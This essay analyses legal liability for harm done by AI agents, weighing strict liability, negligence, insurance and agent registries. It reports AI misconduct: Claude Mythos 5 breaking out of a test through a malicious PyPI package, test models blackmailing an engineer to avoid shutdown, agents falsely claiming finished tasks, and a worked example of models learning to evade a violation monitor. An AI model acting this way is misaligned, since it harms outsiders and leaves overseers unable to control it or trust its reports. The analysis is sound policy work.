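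Some scholars would avoid that inquiry by making the keeper of an AI system strictly liable, as the law often does for dangerous animals. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was strong. In some places, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed applying the law on domestic animals to robots in 2009. An animal's keeper chose to have it, benefits from it and decides where it goes, and the same is true of the furniture maker and its agent.

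The argument is strongest if care can't make agents safe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care still leaves outsiders at risk. Even with the password block, the agent causes an average of $300 of harm a year, and under a negligence rule, that cost falls on suppliers, who didn't choose to use an agent.

The comparison with dogs is imperfect because owners of AI agents can learn more from each other's incidents. Every copy of a model shares the same policy, so if one firm's agent breaks into an account, thousands of other firms have arguably learned that theirs might do it too. A dog owner learns little about their own dog when a neighbour's dog bites someone. A breeder also only partly determines a dog's temperament, whereas the model company trained the model and sold it.

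That is a reason to put liability on the developer instead. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability can handle systems that keep changing, and that lawsuits would produce information regulators could use. The developer has seen the test results, can fix the fault for every customer and can spread the cost across all of them. The weakness of developer liability is that customers use a general-purpose model in very different ways. The model company didn't know that the purchasing agent could search old emails for passwords. If it were liable for everything its customers' agents did, it would have to watch them all closely or refuse the risky ones.

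Ferguson made a related point in 2024, when he dissented from a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer was going to break the law, not merely because someone could misuse its product. But he was addressing dishonest customers, and the furniture maker was honest.

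### Would strict liability discourage useful agents?

A company that pays for all the harm its agent does, but receives only part of the benefit, may use the agent too little. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the furniture maker $200 a year after costs, and its customers gain another $250 through lower prices. With the password block on, the agent does $300 of harm a year, so it is worth having because the total benefit is $450. But under strict liability the furniture maker would lose $100 a year and switch it off. If the customers gained nothing, switching it off would be right, but under negligence the furniture maker would keep it running.

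Lemley and Casey, two law professors whom Kolt quotes, warn that charging for bad outcomes may have unpredictable effects if nobody knows how a robot will behave. For example, a furniture maker that can't tell whether its agent does $300 or $30,000 of harm a year may stop using it. Kolt adds that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could drive away large developers such as OpenAI and Google, and leave the work to smaller firms that do it less safely.

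Polinsky and Shavell made a broader case against product liability in 2010. They argued that for widely sold products, customers and regulators already punish unsafe manufacturers, so the lawsuits may cost more than they are worth. That is plausible when an agent harms its own user, but much less convincing when it harms the hinge supplier, who never bought the agent and can't punish anyone by choosing a different one.

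People who warn about discouraging useful agents also tend to overlook what the agent replaces. The furniture maker is already strictly liable for wrongs its human buyers commit at work. If a human buyer did $400 of harm a year and the agent did $300, a company liable for both would have a reason to prefer the agent. If it were liable only for the human, it would have a reason to prefer the agent even if the agent did $800 of harm. Ayres and Balkin, whom Kolt also cites, object to this and argue that people shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

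## Can the deployer who pays fix the agent's behaviour?

Waymo writes its own software, but most deployers of AI agents rent a model from another company. If a court makes the furniture maker pay $60,000 because its purchasing agent used a salesperson's password, the furniture maker can take several useful precautions, but it can't retrain the model.

In the hinge case, the two companies' options are roughly these:

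| Step | Who can take it | Effect on the password problem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Deployer | The agent can't search old emails, so it finds no password |
| Change its instructions | Deployer | The agent has an order to use only the company's own logins, which it may not follow |
| Add a check | Deployer | A person or a program approves each login |
| Switch supplier | Deployer | A different model does the work, perhaps with different faults |
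| Stop using the agent | Deployer | The risk ends, and so do the savings |
| Retrain the model | Developer | Every copy becomes less likely to use passwords it finds |
| Filter its actions | Developer | The service blocks such logins for all customers |
| Withdraw the release | Developer | Nobody can rent the faulty model |

The most dependable step a deployer can take is to narrow the agent's permissions, because an agent that can't open old emails can't find a password in them, however it was trained. But the agent may need those emails to see what suppliers charged last year.

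Instructions are less dependable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted access to their own virtual computers, and they could edit the files that held their instructions. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without making sure the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so a deployer who supervises an agent by asking it what it did could easily be misled.

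Automatic checks work better on some models than on others. Anthropic's coding tool has a check that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The company tested it on records of three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The check would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

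A deployer can get more control by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Some agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study ran on one, Kimi K2.5. But few furniture makers employ anyone who could retrain a model, and a furniture maker that retrained one would be taking on much of the developer's job.

### How the bill could reach the developer

A deployer that can't fix the model can try to make the developer pay for the harm, which would give the developer a reason to fix it. The most direct way is an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include one, but it covers only claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also describe an indemnity for intellectual property claims over a model's output. An indemnity for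 intellectual property claims wouldn't help the furniture maker, whose supplier is complaining about a break-in.

Anthropic's customers must also indemnify the company against claims related to the data they supply or to uses that violate its usage policy.

Without an indemnity, the furniture maker could pay the supplier and then sue the model company for some or all of the money, which is called a recourse claim. Developers' terms limit how much it could recover. Anthropic caps its liability to a customer at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Google has a similar 12-month cap, "limited to the amount you paid us to use the Gemini API", and that OpenAI's cap for individual users is the greater of 12 months' payments or $100.

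Anthropic's liability cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and its terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's business terms make an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, according to ConductAtlas. That exception could matter if a developer knew that its model used other people's passwords and kept selling it unchanged.

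These caps bind customers, who agreed to them. The hinge supplier didn't agree to them, so it can still sue the model company for the full $60,000 if it can overcome the other obstacles to a negligence claim.

The developer could also lose revenue if customers stopped using a model that got them into trouble, or paid less for it. Anthropic's commercial customers can end their contracts at any time. But only a few companies make models good enough for the hardest agent work, and a deployer that switches has to test its agent again. It may not get better terms, since Anthropic and Google have similar liability caps.

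### 10,000 deployers with the same flaw

Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, and a flaw in it occasionally makes an agent send one supplier's confidential prices to another. Each incident costs the deployer $4,000 in compensation. On average, a deployer has one incident every 20 years and so loses $200 a year. Together, the 10,000 deployers lose $2 million a year. The developer could fix the flaw for $500,000.

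The fix would prevent enough harm to pay for itself in three months, but no deployer has much reason to demand it. In a typical year, about 9,510 deployers have no incident, 475 have one and 12 have two or more. A deployer with one incident can't tell whether the cause was the model, its own instructions or bad luck. Finding out would probably cost more than the $200 a year the deployer stands to save. Checking the agent's outgoing messages isn't worth it either if that costs $300 a year.

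The obstacle is the cost of claiming, not the liability cap. If each deployer pays the developer $12,000 a year, a $4,000 loss is well under the cap. But under Anthropic's terms, an American customer has to take a dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco and can't join a class action. Anthropic also provides the service "as is", so the customer would have trouble finding a promise that Anthropic had broken. Few companies would spend $20,000 on lawyers for a doubtful chance of recovering $4,000. If all the affected deployers could sue together, their claim would be about $2 million, which might justify $300,000 in legal costs.

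The model's price is unlikely to reflect the flaw. If every deployer knew about the flaw, each should be willing to pay $200 less, which would cost the developer up to $2 million a year. But most deployers have never seen an incident, and $200 is less than 2% of what they pay.

Losing customers could hurt the developer more. If it earns a profit of $6,000 a year on each customer, losing 84 of them for a year, or about one in six of the deployers that had an incident, would cost slightly more than the fix. A deployer that compared the costs would probably stay, because switching might cost thousands of dollars to save $200 a year. But a manager who has just had to apologise to a supplier may switch without comparing them.

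The developer is also the only company that could easily see the pattern. If a tenth of the affected deployers complained, the developer would receive about 50 reports of the same mistake a year. Anthropic's terms let it use any feedback customers send, but it may not train models on commercial customers' prompts and outputs. This restriction protects confidential information, but it means Anthropic would have to recreate the mistake in its own training examples.

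### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. For the leaked prices, that party is the developer, which can end the problem for $500,000. Checks by all 10,000 deployers would cost $3 million a year, which is more than the harm.

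The hinge case is different because the furniture maker's password block would have cost less than the harm it prevented. Under Calabresi's test, the loss could even fall on the victim, since the supplier could have told its sales staff, at almost no cost, not to email passwords. In general, the deployer can more easily limit what an agent has access to, while the developer can more easily change how the model tends to use that access.

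A court would struggle to estimate what a change in training costs. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that courts ask an easier question about who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the answer. For a flaw that each customer sees about once in 20 years, the developer is best placed, and the court needn't know whether the fix costs $500,000 or $50 million. If the fix costs too much, the developer can leave the flaw alone and pay for the harm.

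When it's unclear who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi argued that the law should bill whoever could most cheaply pay the other party to act. This usually favours billing the developer too, because it already has a contract with every deployer and could offer them all a discount for turning on a safety setting. 10,000 deployers would find it hard to organise a joint payment to the developer.

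Joint liability would avoid the choice between developer and deployer by letting the victim collect the whole amount from either company. An outsider usually can't see whether the model or the deployer's setup was at fault, and it seems unfair to make the victim find out before getting paid. The suppliers whose prices leaked never agreed to the contract's cap or to arbitration, so they could claim directly from the developer. If half of them did, the developer would face bills of $1 million a year and have a good reason to spend $500,000 on a fix.

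One argument against joint liability is that victims will tend to pursue whichever company has more money. That is often the developer, which could have to pay for harm that happened because deployers gave their agents far too much access. Splitting damages can also weaken both companies' reasons to be careful. Suppose a deployer could prevent $200 of harm a year with a $150 check. If it expects to pay only half of any damages, the check would save it only $100, so it won't buy the check. A court could make the deployer pay all the damages because it skipped a worthwhile precaution, but then the two companies would again have to argue about fault.

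The developer could also use its contracts to make deployers reimburse it, which would shift the cost back to companies that can't fix the model. Joint liability would therefore work better if the law stopped developers from passing on the cost of flaws in the model, but let them recover money from a deployer that had been careless about the permissions it gave the agent. The two companies would still have to argue about which kind of failure had occurred, but the victim could collect damages without waiting for the outcome.

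### Would the developer fix the policy or only the penalised case?

A developer that receives the bills might train its model to avoid only the behaviour that led to them. For example, Waymo's school-bus recall corrected one fault, but its cars continued to pass buses for other reasons.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a similar problem at Anthropic. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such tests.

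| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI in a situation like the tests behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

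(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Training on situations like the tests lowered the score, especially when the examples included reasons. But it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice examples worked better in those audits, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma of its own and took no action. Kutasov and colleagues think these examples taught the model why some actions are better than others, which it could apply elsewhere.

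The company saw the same thing in a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained the model on situations like the tests, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But the model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

If a regulator had fined Anthropic for each blackmail attempt in situations like these tests, the fines would have almost disappeared after the narrow training, and the regulator would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues make the related point about their own work that training on the test is risky because it removes the evidence of misbehaviour but leaves most of the misbehaviour in place.

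The broader fix was no more expensive in this case, since it needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples. But it took research to find, and the details mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. A developer that is liable only for blackmail has little reason to do that research once the blackmail stops.

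The same correction can also teach different models different lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. In the hinge case, an example of an agent declining to use the salesperson's password could teach the agent to stay out of that supplier's accounts, or to use only the passwords its employer has given it. The furniture maker would want the broader lesson, but either would prevent a repeat of the violation it paid for.

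Teaching reasons doesn't always work either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, so the earlier results shouldn't be taken as a general solution.

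More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models more than four times as large. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which probably made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test. A penalty might work similarly. A developer liable for every form of unauthorised access has more reason to look for a general fix than one liable only for password theft.

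### What Anthropic changed after its models broke into real systems

Anthropic had far more control over its models than a deployer would have, and it still struggled to explain what had gone wrong in 2026. By September it had found a fourth incident, after already disclosing three break-ins. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a target machine, but a configuration error let it reach real systems. An outside company had built the test environments. Anthropic names it as Irregular in its report on the other three incidents.

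The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its actions as part of a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

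Under Calabresi's test, whoever set up the exercise was probably the cheapest cost avoider, since disconnecting a test computer from the internet costs very little. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it also thinks the models should have behaved better when the isolation failed, and only Anthropic could change that behaviour.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also asked outside testers to state clearly which systems a model may attack, and to check beforehand that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. For several weeks it paused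 the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

Anthropic then searched the training of Mythos 5 and found no single cause, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included a few exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting this. Anthropic left them out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, so the company released it. Later experiments suggested that the exercises hadn't made the model particularly lazy, and that removing them had probably made it behave worse.

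This resembles the choice a robotaxi company faces when a more cautious driving policy would bring in fewer fares. A larger expected penalty could have changed Anthropic's decision only if the company had known how much harm to expect. Its tests showed a small difference between the versions, within the range it had seen before, and had not revealed anything as serious as the PyPI incident. Liability might have done more good earlier, by giving the company a reason to test for such behaviour.

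Newer models do better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%, so the improvement looks large partly because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Anthropic hadn't been tracking the main fault, a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, until it investigated the incidents. It attributes the decline in that habit to training changes it had made independently, so the decline isn't evidence that the company responded to the incidents, let alone to liability.

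It's hard to tell whether liability influenced Anthropic's changes. Neither the summary nor the discussion in its assessment mentions liability, but a company is unlikely to admit in a public report that it fears lawsuits. Anthropic says it began looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. Anthropic also had customers and a reputation for safety to protect, and its staff presumably didn't want their models attacking strangers. As with Waymo, these motives would have encouraged the same changes as a fine.

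### Penalties for being caught

A penalty that depends on detection can be avoided by obeying the rule or by not getting caught. Training can favour software that hides violations, even if no one intends this.

Suppose a developer rewards a model with 10 points for finishing a task and deducts 30 points whenever a monitor flags a violation. In one exercise, the model can finish the task only by breaking into another computer. It can give up, break in openly, or break in by a route the monitor usually misses.

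| What the model does | Chance of a flag | Reward | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks in openly | 90% | 10 | 27 | −17 |
| Breaks in quietly | 20% | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Training pushes the model towards whatever scores best, which here is breaking in quietly. If the penalty rises to 60 points, the quiet break-in scores −2 and giving up becomes the best choice. But if the model finds a route that the monitor flags only 10% of the time, the score is back to 4. Another solution is to reward the model for giving up when a task is impossible, as Anthropic's omitted exercises did. If honestly giving up also earns 10 points, no break-in can score higher, even if the monitor never flags it.

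Anthropic evidently takes this problem seriously. It modified the monitor it uses during training so the model would have no reason to evade it. It also tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its private reasoning, because the model could learn to hide what it is thinking. In 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised this reasoning in some training runs.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor even if the model hasn't learned to hide anything. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. But when it gave the records of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor that looks for reckless behaviour, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

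Companies have a similar incentive not to look for violations by their own agents. Suppose a developer's agents commit 500 violations a year, outsiders detect a tenth of them, and the fine is $3,000 per violation. The developer pays $150,000. If it searches its own records, finds all 500 and reports them, it pays $1.5 million. A legislature could remove this incentive by charging only $300 for each violation that a company reports itself. The total would then be $150,000 either way, and a developer that searched its records would know what to fix.

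An audit can look beyond the violations that led to a penalty. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to its records and employees. A second look is useful because Anthropic's own first search, which covered about 141,000 records, missed an incident from January. Anthropic later scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. An auditor could also run tests that the developer hasn't seen, which would help show whether a fix works only on the case that led to the fine. The auditor would have to keep changing those tests, or the developer could train on them too.

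A duty to find the cause would push a developer towards the general fix. After a break-in, the developer would have to examine the model's training, look for related behaviour and explain what it had changed. Lindsey sees a growing need for this kind of investigation as models misbehave in more serious ways. But Anthropic couldn't find a single cause even with full access to its own model, so developers required by law to name one might offer a plausible story instead. A more realistic law would require a thorough search and evidence from new tests that the behaviour has become less common.

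## What if the violation is unseen, the owner unknown or the owner unable to pay?

A red-light ticket works because a camera records the car, the plate identifies its owner, and most owners can pay $100. An AI agent usually has nothing monitoring it and no identifier that links it to its owner, and it can do more harm than its owner could pay for.

### Finding violations without a camera

The hinge supplier would notice the break-in because its reserved stock was gone. If the agent had only read the salesperson's emails to learn what other customers paid, the supplier might never have known. The furniture maker might not have known either, unless someone there read the agent's logs.

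When only some violations are discovered, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. The table applies that rule to the $60,000 break-in and to a furniture maker with $2 million in assets.

| Share of break-ins found | Fine needed | What the company pays per break-in, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $6 million | $20,000 |
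| 1 in 1,000 | $60 million | $2,000 |

Raising the fine above $2 million makes no difference to this company, because it can't pay more than it has. Economists had tended to group wrongdoers who escape detection with those who can't pay, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. A larger fine can make up for poor detection only if the owner has the money to pay it, so for a small company it's better to detect more of the violations.

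Kolt argues that ordinary monitoring may not work on agents, which act very fast, in large numbers and for reasons that are hard to interpret. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activity visible. The simplest kind is a log of everything an agent does, but somebody still has to check it. Suppose a company's agents log into other firms' systems 100,000 times a year, 50 of them with a password they shouldn't have. An inspector who checks 1,000 logins at random has a 1% chance of finding any particular one of the 50, and about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The fine for each violation found would therefore have to be 100 times the harm it caused. The multiplier would be known, since the inspector chose how many logins to check.

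Software could check every login, but it might not recognise a violation. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. Logs also contain confidential emails and prices, and they might incriminate the company that keeps them. Some Australian companies had no record of who was driving their vans, and a deployer could keep equally poor records of its agents. A law that requires logs would have to set the penalty for a missing log at least as high as the penalty for the violation it could have revealed.

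Legislators can also make companies report their own incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that these include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If the state would discover one hidden incident in ten, the expected penalty for hiding one is at most $100,000, which some companies would pay to avoid the publicity. The duty also applies only to these developers, so a furniture maker whose agent steals a password wouldn't have to report it.

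SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and whistleblowers can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter concealment. Suppose the furniture maker discovers the break-in and would have to pay the supplier $60,000 if it reported it. If outsiders uncover only one hidden break-in in 100, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $6 million. But if five employees know about it and each has a 10% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 41%, so a penalty of about $150,000 is enough.

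The company could respond by letting fewer people see the logs. If only two employees see them, the chance that someone reports the violation falls to 19%. If nobody reads the logs, no employee will know of a violation to report, so whistleblower protection works best alongside a duty to review the logs.

### What takes the place of a number plate?

Even if somebody sees the violation, it may be unclear whose agent committed it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI visits the homeowner. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will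 claim the agent that approved one of the connections.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might matter in law. Thin identity ties an agent's action to the person or firm it was acting for, roughly as a number plate ties a car to its owner. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, which they define by its goals, whatever model or computer it runs on. The 17 copies might count as one agent if they all pursue the same goal, or as 17 if each pursues only its own task.

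Their solution to both problems is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. It would be a legal entity like a company, with human owners on a public record but AI agents running it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. In the hinge case, it would work roughly like this:

1. The furniture maker registers an A-corp and gives its purchasing agent a private digital key.
2. The agent signs each order with the key. The supplier's website checks the signature against a national registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.
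3. If the agent hands work to other agents, it gives them narrower permissions. One might be allowed to compare prices, and another to spend up to $100.
4. The signatures leave a record of who authorised what, so investigators can trace a bad order back to the furniture maker.

The supplier wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop can accept a credit card without knowing much about the customer. Scholars have also proposed simpler identifiers for AI systems. Arbel and colleagues think these could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

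They don't expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian can't check the credentials of the driverless car that hits them, and a seller of illegal goods may prefer not to ask. They would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check the credentials of the agents they deal with. A business that didn't check could share liability for harm the agent caused. A narrower version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

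A registry would work quite well for orders and payments, where a business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would help much less with the break-in, because the agent used the salesperson's login and would have looked like the salesperson. People acting for themselves wouldn't have to register, so the easiest way for an unregistered agent to get around the registry would be to claim to be human. A missing registration would therefore be harder to spot than a missing license plate, because the agent may look like an ordinary customer.

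Krook considers what happens when an agent's user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. He describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. In February 2026, one listing was for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of Soho House in Barcelona for "My human David". If the errand had been to deliver stolen goods, the police would have had a first name, an address and perhaps a cryptocurrency payment as leads.

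Open-weight models are even harder to police because people can run them on their own computers, where no service provider keeps a log or can suspend the account. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI model, available online, that outsiders had stripped of most of its safeguards. They argue that if A-corps were widespread, an unregistered agent would have trouble buying computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue. That should limit large operations, but it won't stop someone who already owns the hardware.

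The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix copies that other people control. It can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it, whereas Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in about two weeks. Liability could still make the developer test more carefully before release, which is its last chance to change every copy.

### Would a penalty deter the agent itself?

Arbel and colleagues argue that a perfect registry wouldn't be enough, because the owner often can't prevent what the agent does. If prevention was impracticable, they write, holding the human principal accountable "supplies no deterrence". They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Walmart might have had no way of knowing it would happen, but the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone.

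This argument is right about precautions, since a fine can't make an owner take one that doesn't exist. But an owner who expects to pay can still use the agent less or choose another model. It also matters whether the deployer or the developer pays, since the developer can retrain a model that the deployer can't. The argument is strongest when neither could have done anything at a reasonable cost.

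For those cases, Arbel and colleagues want the agent to have something to lose. An A-corp would own the money and computing power its agents need. If the agents broke the law, a court could take some of these resources, making their goals harder to reach. To be deterred, the agents would only have to recognise that they can do less with less money, even if they felt no fear and didn't care about the law.

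However, fining the wrong agent achieves nothing. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

Outsiders can't easily tell which AI agents share a goal, so Arbel and colleagues would let the agents group themselves. The agent that holds an A-corp's main key has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, because the law would treat anything they did with those powers as the A-corp's own act. An A-corp that gave those powers to the wrong agents would tend to lose its money and disappear. Those that survived would behave more or less like single agents, without anyone having to settle the philosophical question of what counts as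 one agent.

The idea is ingenious, but nobody has tried it in practice. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, and an agent that knows a fine will come out of its budget may well take that into account. But Claude Mythos 5 kept treating real computers as part of a simulation, and a model that makes that mistake would presumably treat the fine as simulated too. An agent that did take the fine seriously might look for ways to break the rule unseen. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that a human owner could withdraw all the A-corp's money, which would leave its agents with nothing to protect.

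### When the harm is larger than the owner's assets

An owner with too few assets to pay what they owe is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people treat any liability above their assets as if it didn't exist. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it ignores the other 99% of the expected harm.

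A $50,000 safety check that halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but save the start-up only $5,000, so the start-up won't buy it. The start-up will also keep running the agent for any profit above $10,000 a year, even though the agent's expected harm is $1 million a year.

Shavell found that negligence rules suffer less from this problem than strict liability. Suppose the check costs $8,000 instead of $50,000. Under strict liability, it still saves the start-up only $5,000, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, a start-up that buys it has been careful enough and owes nothing after an accident, so it saves the full $10,000. This complicates the case for making deployers strictly liable, at least for small companies. At $50,000, the start-up wouldn't buy the check under either rule.

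One remedy is to hold liable a richer party that can influence the start-up. Shavell mentions employers and parent companies, and the developer of an AI agent would often fit. A government can also require every company that runs such an agent to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance.

Full insurance for the start-up would cost about $1 million a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, so the start-up would have a reason to run the agent only if the agent was worth that much. Its safety spending would depend on what the insurer can see. If the insurer can verify the $50,000 check, it can cut the premium by $500,000, and the start-up will buy the check. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same whatever the start-up does, and the start-up has no reason to spend anything on safety because it no longer has even its own $1 million at risk.

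A minimum capital rule doesn't have that drawback, since the company's own money stays at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that it can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. But a minimum capital rule shuts out companies whose agents would do more good than harm, which is why the best minimum in his model is always lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance can shut out useful companies too. The start-up's agent would be worth running if it earned $2 million over the year, but the start-up would have to hand over everything it owns before earning any of that money.

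### What insurers are doing

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation from a company's general liability policy. The definition of generative AI, given in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", including code. That would include most of today's AI agents. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

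Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, told Claims Journal that without them insurers might refuse some customers altogether. That's a fair point, since a bakery with a chatbot still needs insurance in case someone slips on the floor. State regulators seem to agree. They had rejected fewer than 1% of the exclusions insurers submitted and approved about 41%, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

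It isn't clear how many companies have lost cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, so a claim might succeed or end in a dispute. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) told brokers that by November the exclusions were spreading and most customers hadn't checked their policies.

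Losing insurance cover could make a rich company more careful, because more of its own money would be at stake. It makes much less difference to the start-up with $1 million, whose victims would then share at most $1 million for $100 million of harm.

Other insurers see a business opportunity. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. It wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. Shavell's argument favours this kind of insurance because the insurer can see how the agents behave and pays for what it fails to block.

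Insurers still have to learn which precautions work. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company aims to help insurers price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't just reuse their old cybersecurity checklists.

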